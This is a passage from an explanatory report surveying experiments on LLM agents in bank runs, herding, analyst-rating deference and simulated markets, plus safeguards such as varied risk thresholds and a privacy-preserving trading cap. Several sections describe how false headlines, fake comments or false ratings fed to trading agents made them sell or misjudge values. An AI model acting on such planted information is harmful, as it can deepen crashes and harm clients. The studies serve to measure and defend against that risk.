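| Borrower | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |

Paying depositors to stay helped least. Promised bonuses add to what the bank owes, so the bank used them sparingly and fewer deposits ended up committed. Coalitions worked best for the bank. All nine remaining failures occurred with the two GPT-5.6 models, and the bank survived every time with the other five.

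Much of the benefit is arithmetic, because if depositors lock up more than $6.52 of the $15, the rest cannot withdraw enough to make the bank insolvent. Coalition members locked up an average of $6.35 in the first round alone. Depositors who had not committed also became less inclined to withdraw. They reported about a 20% chance of withdrawing when others could form a coalition, compared with the 53% that depositors approached in the basic version. One Claude Sonnet 5 depositor cited the total that others had committed and put its chance of withdrawing at 5%. However, the coalition and agreement games also gave agents more up-to-date information, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that information from the effect of the promises.

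A coalition of this kind resembles a redemption gate that depositors impose on themselves. To join one in a real run, a company would have to let its treasury agent give up access to cash, possibly including payroll money, before anyone knew whether the bank would survive. Someone would also have to enforce the promise not to withdraw against a depositor who wanted to break it an hour later.

### Depositors who read one another's posts

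Agents in the first two experiments could not pass on rumours. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) built a simulation around rumours, with three banks modelled on SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank. Each bank has 50 depositors. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini decides whether each depositor withdraws or stays, and can write a post that the depositor's contacts read in the next round. Its prompt gives the depositor's tolerance for risk, trust in the bank's figures, trust in social media and insurance status. It also includes the bank's finances, the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round, and recent posts from the depositor's contacts.

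Rajan and Ruaño based the network on tweets about SVB from March 2023, in which a few accounts received most of the attention. They used the timing of tweets to estimate how strongly talk about SVB spread to other banks. The estimated effect on the safer regional bank was about a fifth of that on First Republic. They set the uninsured share at 93% of depositors for SVB, 68% for First Republic and 40% for the regional bank.

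In the one full LLM simulation reported in detail, SVB failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40%. The regional bank lost 6% and survived. This matches the order of events in 2023, but partly by design, because SVB's decline is scripted and the simulator closes SVB at a lower level of withdrawals than the other two banks. The withdrawal rate was 81% for uninsured depositors and 35% for insured ones. Those rates look too high for banks that lost at most 40% of their deposits, possibly because withdrawal requests above a limit of 10% of deposits per round lapse.

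A larger set of simulations switched the connections between banks on and off, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Connections switched on | How often First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News about SVB spreading to First Republic | 5% |
| Social network among depositors | 5% |
| Depositors shared by both banks | 20% |
| Shared depositors and social network | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

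Depositors with accounts at both banks spread alarm from one bank to the other, and the social network then amplified it. Treasury agents could connect banks in a similar way if companies with accounts at several banks gave their agents access to the same social media feeds.

However, the prompt tells the model that a depositor is more likely to withdraw if contacts are worried or many people withdrew in the last round, so these results are not evidence that LLM agents copy one another by nature. The main patterns also stayed the same when Rajan and Ruaño replaced the LLM with a simple formula that combined the bank's condition, social signals and recent withdrawals. The contagion therefore comes mostly from the network and the rules, not from anything particular to language models.

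They also had a different aim, which was to imitate human depositors. Compared with people in a laboratory experiment, the model reacted in the same direction to a riskier bank, but its responses varied less. Kazinnik, one of the economists behind *Ex Machina*, likewise used an LLM to stand in for members of the public in *Bank Run, Interrupted*. That paper tests how a bank's messages affect withdrawals after a post spreading panic goes viral. Simulations of this kind may help a bank prepare for human customers, but they provide little evidence about what a company's treasury agent would do.

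### Why the results differ

| | Anand and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Rajan and Ruaño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 30 fund investors | 15 bank depositors | 50 depositors at each of three banks |
| What they see | The rules, and θ exactly or with an error | Own balance and the bank's totals from the last round | The bank's finances, last round's withdrawals and contacts' posts |
| Communication | None | None, except under commitments | Posts to contacts |
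| Repetition | Once for LLMs, 500,000 times for Q-learners | Up to 12 rounds | 50 rounds |
| Models | DeepSeek R1-0528 and Q-learning | Seven models from 2026 | GPT-4.1 mini |

The results of the first two experiments can be reconciled. Depositors in the bank game earn 11.4% by staying if nobody runs. In the fund game, the same reward corresponds to θ of about 0.56, well inside the range where the LLM agents split. The fund's investors decided once, so they could not react to the split. In the bank game, a similar split in round 1 would appear in the bank's accounts in round 2 and give the remaining depositors a reason to leave. The LLM agents refrained from running on the fund only when staying was the better choice whatever the others did, and Fu and colleagues did not test a bank that strong.

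Seeing each other's choices can also help agents cooperate. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, had groups of identical LLM agents choose in turn between a safe payoff of 2 and a joint project that paid 4 if enough of them joined and nothing otherwise. Each agent saw the earlier choices. In groups of five where three had to join, the simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them. With one agent's choices reversed, groups still succeeded 97% of the time. With four reversed, enough agents chose to join in 78% of rounds before the reversals, but the project succeeded in only 12%.

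Most of that drop came directly from the reversed choices, but the unaffected agents also became less willing to join, and their decisions tended to follow what they could see. The project was easier to sustain than the bank because it needed only three of the five agents, and no agent's refusal destroyed the others' contributions. A feed showing that most companies are keeping their deposits might similarly make treasury agents less likely to withdraw, but a false feed could make them more likely to.

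### From a stated game to a company's cash

All these agents received a clear description of the problem, and the LLMs probably recognised it. Some of *Ex Machina*'s agents explicitly identified it as a global game when they had private signals. Anand and colleagues argue that the agents cannot simply have recalled a known solution, because they disagreed when θ was known. But economic theory has no single answer in that case, so agents that had memorised the theory could still have disagreed.

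The wording of the problem mattered somewhat. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of money and funds, more agents chose the equivalent of staying. When they described the fund in ordinary language without the formula, redemptions hardly changed, which suggests that the agents did not depend on seeing it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which covers a wider range of games, reports that models became more self-interested when the prompt stated numerical payoffs. A real treasury agent gets no list of payoffs and would first have to work out that a run was possible.

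A company's treasury agent would also have different instructions. *Ex Machina*'s agents had to maximise their return, and ignoring default risk follows from that goal. A company that needs the money for payroll cares more about losing it than about earning extra. At θ = 0.8, staying in the fund pays $1.60 on average but carries a 20% chance of losing everything. An LLM agent instructed to protect the principal would correctly redeem, as the Q-learners did. The LLMs' insensitivity to default risk may therefore disappear once an owner sets the goal. In the bank game, the model was prompted to simulate "the behavior of a single depositor", so part of the panic could reflect the model's portrayal of how people act in a run.

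None of these prompts included the fact that the other investors were copies of the same model. The experiments therefore do not show whether an agent given this fact would predict the others' choices better, or whether it would then stay or withdraw.

The number of agents is less of a problem, since a few dozen large depositors were enough to endanger SVB. But real depositors' aims differ from one another. Insured households have little reason to leave, some companies may be reluctant to upset a bank that lends to them, and others can move all their money in minutes. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik proposed, as a next step, studying groups that mix Q-learners, LLMs and more human-like agents, and testing whether redemption fees and gates affect each type differently.

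## Laboratory tests of whether language models follow other traders

Each withdrawal from a bank changes what the other depositors receive, so an agent that withdraws after others do may be protecting itself rather than copying them. A trading experiment can remove this complication by making each trader's profit depend only on the price and the asset's eventual value. Other people's trades then matter only for the information they contain.

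### A market in which copying is visible

Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals*, ran such an experiment with 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. They based it on Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky's 1998 model. Groups of eight traded an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 lire, an invented currency. In each of eight rounds, a computer picked one person, who could buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. The others saw the trade and the new price.

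Each trader also had a private signal, either white or blue. It was white 70% of the time if the asset was worth 100, and blue 70% of the time if the asset was worth 0.

Before seeing the signal, participants stated what they would do if it was white and what they would do if it was blue. Someone who would buy on white and sell on blue is using their own information, which counts as rational in the experiment. Someone who would buy either way is ignoring that information, which counts as herding if most earlier trades were purchases and as contrarian trading if most were sales. An observer who saw only the purchase could not tell these cases apart.

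The experiment had two versions. In the *certain-news* version, the formula that sets the price assumes that every trader has a signal. Each trade then moves the price to reflect all the information it reveals, and a trader's best choice is always to follow their own signal. In the *uncertain-news* version, the formula assumes only a 15% chance that any news has arrived, and treats trades as random if none has. Traders with a signal know that news has arrived, so they see that the price moves too little in response to trades, and herding can be profitable.

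### One decision in numbers

Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated the experiment with LLMs in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. In a later presentation, Hansen and Lee (2026) work through one decision from the uncertain-news version. The six earlier rounds had produced four purchases, one sale and one decision not to trade, so purchases outnumbered sales by three.

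The odds that the asset is worth 100 start at 1 to 1. The price formula multiplies them by only about 1.17 for each purchase in the lead, because it treats most trades as random. Three of these give odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a price of 62 lire. A trader with a signal knows that each earlier trader had one too with 95% probability, so the right multiplier for that trader is about 2.26. Three of these give odds of 11.5 to 1. The trader's own signal then changes the odds again:

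- White: 11.5 × 7/3 = 27 to 1, or a value of 96 lire.
- Blue: 11.5 × 3/7 = 4.9 to 1, or a value of 83 lire.

Both values are above 62, so the trader should buy whatever the signal. A lead of two purchases would have been enough for this to hold. With a lead of one, the value after a blue signal is 49 lire, below the price of 54, so selling is better.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 on white and 30 on blue, and chose to buy on white and sell on blue. Those values would be right for someone who had seen no trades. It expected to gain 32 lire by selling on blue. Given the earlier trades, however, the sale would lose 21 lire on average.

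### What the models did

Hansen and Lee used four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played all eight traders in four sessions of each version, for about 256 pairs of choices per version. The prompts gave the models much the same instructions as the human participants received, then listed the current price, the past trades and the agent's own earlier choices and reasons.

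| Choice | People, certain news | LLMs, certain news | People, uncertain news | LLMs, uncertain news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Don't trade on either signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against either signal | 3% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

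Hansen and Lee report that LLMs followed their private signals 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. Information cascades made up 0–9% of the LLMs' decisions and about 20% of people's, though only 12% of people's in the uncertain-news version. When LLMs made the same trade regardless of their private signal, they always traded against the majority.

Hansen and Lee estimate by simulation that people also herded rarely, in about 5% of decisions in the certain-news version and 6% in the other. The LLMs' rate of zero is therefore only a small improvement in herding. Much of the wider gap between LLMs and people comes from people who bet against the crowd or declined to trade.

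Much of the pattern arises because the models tend to ignore earlier trades. In the certain-news version, the price reaches 84 lire once purchases outnumber sales by two. An agent that never values the asset above 70 will sell at that price whichever signal it receives, which counts as contrarian. In the uncertain-news version, the price passes 70 only when purchases outnumber sales by six, so the same agent almost always appears rational. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about other traders. The models considered the market trend or past trades in only about 10% of their written explanations in that version.

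Hansen and Lee also tried 20 rounds instead of eight, and a payoff of £1 million per lira. Herding stayed at or near zero.

A third version is closer to a bank deposit, because the price stays at 50 whatever traders do. As in the simplest cascade model, herding becomes profitable once one side leads by two trades. The LLMs still followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would have been more profitable in 38%. This is some evidence against cascades of withdrawals among agents that have separate information. The experiment did not test the other reason to withdraw when others do, which is that their withdrawals weaken the bank.

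### Would newer models herd more?

Three of the four models came out in 2024, and Claude 3.7 came out in early 2025. Hansen and Lee still used the same four in a March 2026 revision and in their presentation that June. A newer model might avoid the mistake in the worked example, which would make it herd more in the uncertain-news version. DeepSeek's R1 already reasoned well about other investors in the *Ex Machina* fund experiment.

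The best test of newer models uses songs instead of assets. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had agents choose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. Some agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared them with people in a 2006 experiment.

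Every model's recommendations changed when it was shown the counts. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times as large as in people, or four times when the songs were also listed in order of popularity. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, shifted less than the others, and GPT-5 nearly matched people when the songs were listed by popularity. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and chose which to download.

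Hansen and Lee's agents had a signal of known accuracy and could convert it into a price with one line of arithmetic. Song lyrics offer nothing so definite, and the counts also influenced which songs an agent read. A treasury agent reading a worrying report about a bank is probably between these two cases, because it has figures to check but isn't told how reliable the report is.

### Agents told when to herd

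A company would presumably want its trading agent to profit from other traders' information, but asking for profit did not achieve this. The agents still did not herd when Hansen and Lee told them to act as a professional trader or robo-adviser that maximises profit. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) gave trading agents a tendency to follow the majority, but only one of four models, Qwen, clearly responded.

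Hansen and Lee then added a line to the prompt whenever they calculated that herding was optimal. They told the agents that the optimal choice was to follow the herd and buy, or sell, regardless of the signal. With this line added, agents herded in 47% of decisions in the uncertain-news version, but Nova Pro never did.

This tests how well the models follow instructions more than how well they judge, and some of the instructions look wrong. For three of the models, the paper counts herding as optimal in 87.5% of decisions, or every round after the first. But the paper's formula requires a lead of two trades before herding is optimal, and at most one trade can have happened before round two.

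Herding can harm a market even when it is sensible for each trader. Hansen and Lee note that it concentrates trades in one direction, which can worsen a fire sale, and that it can spread to other markets. Like any cascade, it can also start from a wrong signal.

Hansen and Lee illustrate the danger by simulating 1,000 markets over 100 rounds, with traders who behave like the agents that received the extra instruction. By the end, the price was within 0.13 lire of the asset's true value in three-quarters of the markets, but in the worst case it was off by 99.99 out of a possible 100. The typical market reached the right price faster than a market with ordinary LLM agents did, but a few very large errors kept the average error from ever falling to zero. A supervisor who saw mostly ordinary days would notice the improvement and could easily miss the risk.

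### Copying an analyst's opinion

LLMs that ignore other traders may still defer to a written opinion. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies, each of which opens with a sentence giving a bullish, neutral or bearish rating. They asked LLMs to read a report and give their own rating, with the analyst's rating left in place, removed, or replaced with a false one.

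| Model | Matches the analyst when the rating is shown | Matches the analyst when it is removed | Matches a false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 87% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 80% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 79% | 60% |
| Gemma 7B | 98% | 88% | 11% |

The false ratings give the clearest evidence of copying. Without any stated rating, GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87% of the time and gave one of the other two answers 13% of the time. If GPT-5 ignored false ratings, its answers should match them in at most 13% of cases, but they matched in 34%. Changing one sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) therefore changed its conclusion in roughly a fifth of cases or more. Gemma 7B, a much smaller model, showed no sign of following false ratings.

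Copying the real ratings did little to improve the models' accuracy. Hu and Zhao compared each rating with the share's later return and found that the analysts were right about 33% of the time. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. GPT-5 scored 33.0% with the analyst's rating and 33.6% without it. Removing both the rating and strongly opinionated sentences improved most models slightly, and GPT-4 reached 35.9%.

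Hansen and Lee's result is compatible with the *Fin-Bias* result because the agents saw other people's views in different forms. In Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, agents saw other traders' views only as a list of purchases and sales, and had to work out what these implied. In *Fin-Bias*, an expert stated the answer at the top of a report that was also the agent's only source of information, so some deference was reasonable.

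For treasury agents, deferring to written opinions may matter more than copying trades. They usually can't see other companies' withdrawals as they happen, but many could read the same analyst note about a bank. If they all adopt its conclusion, that one analyst's opinion becomes a common signal.

### When every agent has the same signal

Hansen and Lee's traders received separate signals, so traders who followed their own signals made a mix of purchases and sales. In the uncertain-news version, three of the four models followed their signals in every decision. If eight copies of one of these models had received the same signal, they would have made the same trade, and the experiment would still have recorded no herding.

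If each signal has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that eight independent signals are all wrong is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000, compared with 30% for one shared signal.

Skill at reading other people's trades could make the result worse. Suppose eight agents share one white signal in the certain-news version, but each believes the others have signals of their own. Every purchase looks like new evidence, so they keep buying and the price climbs to 99.9 lire, although a single white signal justifies only 70. Agents that ignored past trades, as Hansen and Lee's mostly did, would stop buying at about 70. But if the price were fixed, as it is for a deposit, it couldn't move to a level where they would stop trading, so all eight would sell at 50 if they shared a blue signal.

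Copies of a model can also share a mistake even when their information differs. Hansen and Lee changed the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, reversing the usual convention. Claude 3.5 then traded the wrong way on both signals in every decision, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. A market made up only of Claude 3.5 traders would have moved in the wrong direction, although no trader copied another.

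Hansen and Lee acknowledge that traders may use AI to interpret news as well as to act on it, which would make their signals more alike. Song reports in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* that LLM agents behave more alike when they retrieve overlapping information. Similar behaviour can be useful if the information is accurate. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), agents that shared accurate information moved prices towards fair value faster.

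Real trading records rarely show whether traders imitated each other or reacted the same way to the same information. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that traded cryptocurrency tokens with real money. In the largest wave of selling, the agents made 438 sales of one token a median of 9.5 seconds apart, a pattern the paper compares to imitation. But the agents all ran on the same Qwen model, so they could also have sold together because they interpreted the same market data in the same way.

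## Simulated markets with many AI traders

Hansen and Lee studied one decision at a time. In larger simulations, dozens or thousands of agents trade over many rounds, and each round's trades change the prices that agents respond to in the next. These simulations can show whether similar decisions build up into a bubble or a wave of selling. The results depend both on the agents and on the assumptions researchers must make about how orders move prices and who is there to buy.

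### From orders to prices

Some simulations use a *call auction*, which collects all the orders in a round and sets the price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose buyers want three shares at up to $16, two more at up to $15 and four more at up to $14. Sellers offer two shares at $13 or more, three at $15 or more and four at $16 or more. At $14, only two shares can trade because sellers offer only two. At $16, only three can trade because buyers want only three. At $15, five can trade, so the price is $15.

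Some simulated markets keep an *order book*, in which unfilled orders wait for a match, as on a real exchange. The simplest use a *price-impact formula*, which moves the price according to the difference between buying and selling, without matching orders.

Researchers often decide in advance what the asset is worth. They can then measure how far the price strays from that value, how similarly the agents trade, and how much their selling lowers prices in the worst cases.

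### Better models, more agreement

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross, Andrew Lo and three colleagues first measured how similarly different models trade. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading situations that varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The models came from a list that runs from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

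If every model buys when an asset is cheap, they will trade alike, and the market benefits. Ross and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's usual response to mispricing from its trades. If a model normally buys 10 units when the price is $10 too low but buys 14 in one situation, the remainder is 4. They then calculated how closely these remainders moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

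Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. A pair's average score on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning) and whether its two models had the same provider together explained 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs. Sharing a provider made no significant difference by itself. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the finding is less certain than the usual statistical tests suggest.

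The remainders are not necessarily mistakes, since it may be reasonable for two models to react to the same trend. But about 0.010 of their 0.021 variance was common to all the models, so r in the correlation formula is about 0.48. Averaging eight models would therefore reduce the variance only to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if the remainders were independent.

### The same agents with true and false information

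Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset was worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66. Each market contained copies of a single LLM and "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. The price changed each round by

δ × (units bought − units sold) / N,

where N is the number of traders and δ sets how easily orders move the price. The LLM agents saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the asset's value.

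As LLM agents replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. With only LLM agents, the average pricing error was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The errors differed because some models traded more than others in response to the same mispricing. For each dollar the asset was underpriced, Gemini bought about 1.5 units and Sonnet about 1.15.

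In another version, every agent read eight comments each round, all saying that the value estimate was 25–30% too high. When the asset was worth $120, an agent that believed them would value it at $92 to $96 and sell at $100, even though it was underpriced by $20. With only LLM agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. Only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders pushed the price in the right direction, as did 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, compared with 100% for all three when the comments were neutral.

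This is close to a worst case because the comments were unanimous, appeared in every round, and told agents to trade on the lower estimate. Part of the result may therefore come from agents following instructions. However, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that a single fake headline made three newer LLMs sell their whole position. In a simulated market of 400 agents that decided in the same way, the headline caused a crash in every run.

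Even with accurate information and neutral comments, prices moved more from round to round as the share of LLM agents rose. Some of that movement is useful, because a price that follows value closely has to jump when the value jumps.

The markets also don't directly test whether more capable models are riskier because they agree more. Each market used copies of one model, and those copies would behave much alike at any level of ability. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models and did worst with both kinds of information, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. A better test would compare markets of several different weaker models with markets of several different stronger ones.

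Song separated the effect of reading the same documents from the effect of seeing the same prices. LLM agents traded cryptocurrencies in replays of past data. They all had the same market data and cautious risk limits, and they could not communicate. The average correlation between their actions was 0.04 when none of the documents they retrieved overlapped and 0.41 when all the documents were the same. In the earlier example of 100 treasury agents, this higher correlation would increase the typical swing in withdrawals from about 9 to about 26. The agents with shared documents did not consistently earn more profit.

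### Portfolios that cut risk together

Agents may also sell because a risk rule requires it, whatever they think of the market, as happened in 1987. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates this for AI advisers that manage people's savings. The simulated advisers are formulas, not LLMs, but the similarity of their opinions is based on measurements of real LLMs.

A few thousand clients hold cash and shares in 20 large US companies, with returns based on real data from 1990 to 2022. Each adviser forms a view of the shares, adjusts the portfolio slightly to match, and checks the portfolio against its risk rules every day. Half of the advisers have a *volatility target*. For a client with 60% in shares, the target is 12% a year, and if the portfolio's measured volatility doubles to 24%, the adviser sells half the shares. Thirty percent of the advisers have a loss limit and halve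 the client's holdings once the portfolio is more than 15% below its peak.

These sales lower a share's price by its daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the agents' outstanding sales, measured in days of normal trading volume. If volatility is 2% and the agents have sold a quarter of a day's volume, the price falls by 2% × √0.25 = 1%. Selling four times as much only doubles the fall. Other investors absorb 5% of the outstanding sales each day.

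Kohli summarises how alike the advisers' opinions are as an effective number of independent investors, which for a very large group is

1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)].

Here h is the share of an adviser's opinion that reflects the individual client, ρ is the correlation between different models, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. Kohli assumes h = 0.4 and takes ρ = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. One provider had about 80% of chatbot use in September 2026, so H is 0.66. The result is 2.0, meaning the average opinion of millions of clients varies as much as the average opinion of two independent people. If no two clients shared a provider, the result would still be only 3.5. With H at 0.66 and h at 0.8, it would be about 6.

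The main measure of damage is how far the agents push down the share index over five days in the worst 1% of cases. This fall is at least 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% when they manage 5%, and 2.16% when they manage 15%. These levels are rough, because another set of runs with what appear to be the same settings gives 1.95% when agents manage 5%.

Daily checks and immediate trading make the falls larger. Kohli compared the AI advisers with automated services called robo-advisers. In this model, the robo-advisers had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates. The worst falls with AI advisers were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those with robo-advisers. Yet annual index volatility was 19.5% without AI advisers and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would probably miss the risk.

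### Past crashes with AI advisers added

Kohli also replayed actual share returns from seven periods of stress and added AI advisers with 10% of the market. In this table, "safeguards" means the combination of varied risk rules, slower selling and a trading cap described below.

| Episode | Actual fall from peak | Extra fall with AI advisers | Extra fall with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |
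| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.1 points | −0.4 points |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.5 points | −1.1 points |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| 2020, Covid crash | 39.7% | 8.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |

The falls are for an equally weighted index of the 20 shares, so they differ from the falls in better-known indexes. The advisers did the most harm in the fast crash of 2020. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, they sold early and bought again before prices reached bottom, so they did not deepen the final low.

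The 8.6 points come from a scenario that assumes a 10% share of the market, and are not a forecast. The replay also assumes that everyone else would have traded exactly as they did. Some investors would have bought at the lower prices, and others might have sold sooner because they expected the advisers to sell. The 2020 returns already include selling by real funds with volatility targets, so the replay adds a second group of such sellers.

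### Varying the rules or varying the models

The most useful part of Kohli's study compares ways of making the advisers act less alike. Each comparison uses the same clients, opinions and share returns with and without the change, so the comparisons are more reliable than the study's overall levels.

| Change | Effect on the worst index falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers | 0% (±5) |
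| Opinions more specific to each client (h = 0.8) | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise added to opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Different risk targets and thresholds | −52% (±6) |
| Cap on advisers' total trading | −35% (±4) |
| Spread trades, different thresholds and cap together | −63% (±4) |

Using more model providers did not help, because an adviser in this simulation that likes one company mostly buys its shares by selling others, which changes the index very little. The index falls when risk rules make many advisers sell everything at once. Varying the rules across advisers reduces that selling, with no measurable cost to clients.

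The best remedy depends on the rule the advisers follow. When they all used a volatility target, giving them different settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, while slower trading reduced them by only 19%. All the advisers see the same rise in volatility, so selling slowly doesn't remove the reason to sell. When they all used loss limits, slower trading reduced the falls by 34%, but varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients hold different proportions of shares, so they already reach their loss limits at different times.

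The choice of model may still matter. The simulation allows opinions to make only small changes to a portfolio, so an adviser cannot read the news and move all its clients into cash, whereas the LLMs in Wang and Saxena's tests did sell everything. Wang and Saxena also found that, without any fake headline, 400 agents based on a model that sells when prices fall deepened a crash like that of 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. If LLMs chose the risk settings, copies of the same model might also choose similar ones.

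Kohli's test of false information shows that having several providers limits the damage from an error in one model, but not from a false report that all of them read. When bad information reached every adviser, the index fell by about 1.2% whether there were a few providers or ten equal ones. When it reached only one provider's advisers, the index fell by 1.05% if that provider had 80% of clients, 0.67% if it had 40%, and 0.19% if it had 10%.

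Varying the thresholds should also help with treasury agents that have rules for leaving a bank. If the 300 companies in the downgrade example had different thresholds, one downgrade would not make them all withdraw. Spreading withdrawals over several days is harder to arrange. Clients who sell shares slowly get better prices, but a company that withdraws slowly during a bank run risks being last in line. It therefore has a reason to abandon the schedule just when the bank needs it to wait.

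### A trading cap that protects client data

The cap in Kohli's table is a type of circuit breaker. Once the advisers' total trading passes 20% of normal daily volume, it limits them to 10%. Applying the cap requires someone to know that total, but advice platforms cannot show one another their clients' trades.

Kohli's solution combines two established techniques. *Secure aggregation* lets the platforms calculate a total without disclosing their own figures. In a simple invented example, platform A's clients have net sales of 5, B's have net sales of 3, and C's have net purchases of 2, so the total is −6. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40 for A and B, 17 for B and C, and 9 for A and C, the reports are:

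- **A:** −5 + 40 + 9 = 44
- **B:** −3 − 40 + 17 = −26
- **C:** 2 − 17 − 9 = −24

The reports add up to −6, the correct total, but no single report reveals what a platform's clients did.

Someone could still learn about a client by comparing the total from day to day. *Differential privacy* prevents this by adding enough random noise to hide any one client's trades. The noise needed does not grow with the number of clients, so it has little effect on the large total produced when many clients sell together. For example, a few hundred units of noise would hide a client who trades one unit but would hardly change a total of several hundred thousand.

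With 10 million clients, the private breaker reduced the worst index falls by 41%, as much as a breaker that used exact totals. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the reduction was only 24%, and noise set off the breaker on an additional 23% of days. By itself, the breaker with exact totals limited trading on about 15% of days. When combined with varied thresholds and slower trading, the breaker did so on only 0.7% of days.

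The advisers' total trading may also help give early warning of market falls. Kohli generated 240 artificial economies with different settings and used the first half of each to predict the worst falls in the second. An index based on total trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in those falls across economies that Kohli had set aside for testing. Concentration among model providers explained none of it. This is encouraging, but the index comes from the same theory as the simulated market, and nobody has tested it on real trades.

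The simulation also moves in one-day steps, so it does not test whether platforms could combine their totals quickly enough in a crash that lasts minutes. It does not test what would happen if a platform reported false figures, either.

### When buyers step back

Kohli's formula uses a square root, so each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, which helps forced selling die out. When Kohli instead made price impact proportional to the amount sold and gave every adviser a risk rule, the worst index falls grew from 3.1% to 10.5% as the advisers' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%.

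The withdrawal of other traders matters even more. In one variation, the agents' trades moved prices up to twice as much in turbulent markets, to represent buyers withdrawing. When Kohli raised that limit from two to three, one of the three simulated economies collapsed as the agents' effect on prices grew without end. The economies with varied rules, slower trading and the cap all stayed stable. The safeguards appear to work under a wide range of assumptions, but whether the market needs them to avoid a collapse depends on how much more the agents' trades move prices in turbulent markets, which nobody has measured for AI advisers.

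In Ross and colleagues' market, a market maker is always ready to trade, at buying and selling prices only 0.5% apart. Buyers can't disappear as they did in 2010, which makes these simulated markets look too safe. But there are also no experienced human investors to notice that an asset worth $120 is selling for $100. The other traders act at random, and a few well-funded bargain hunters could have reduced the errors caused by the false comments. Their absence makes the markets look too fragile. It is unclear from the simulations alone which effect is larger.

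Most simulations with call auctions also forbid borrowing and short selling. A trader may overpay for a share, but no lender can force a sale. These markets are therefore much more useful for studying bubbles than for studying fire sales.

### Bubbles depend on the model and the prompt

Two research teams placed LLMs in nearly the same call-auction market, based on a classic experiment in which people regularly create bubbles. Traders start with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each share pays an average dividend of 0.7 per round, cash earns 5% interest, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end. A share is therefore always worth 0.7/0.05 = 14.

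*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), also titled *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, tested six models and ran 19 markets with people. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models. The table shows how far the price typically was from 14, measured as root mean squared error.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
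| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Least accurate model | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Most accurate model | 0.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.03 (DeepSeek V3) |
| People | 20.7 | Not tested |

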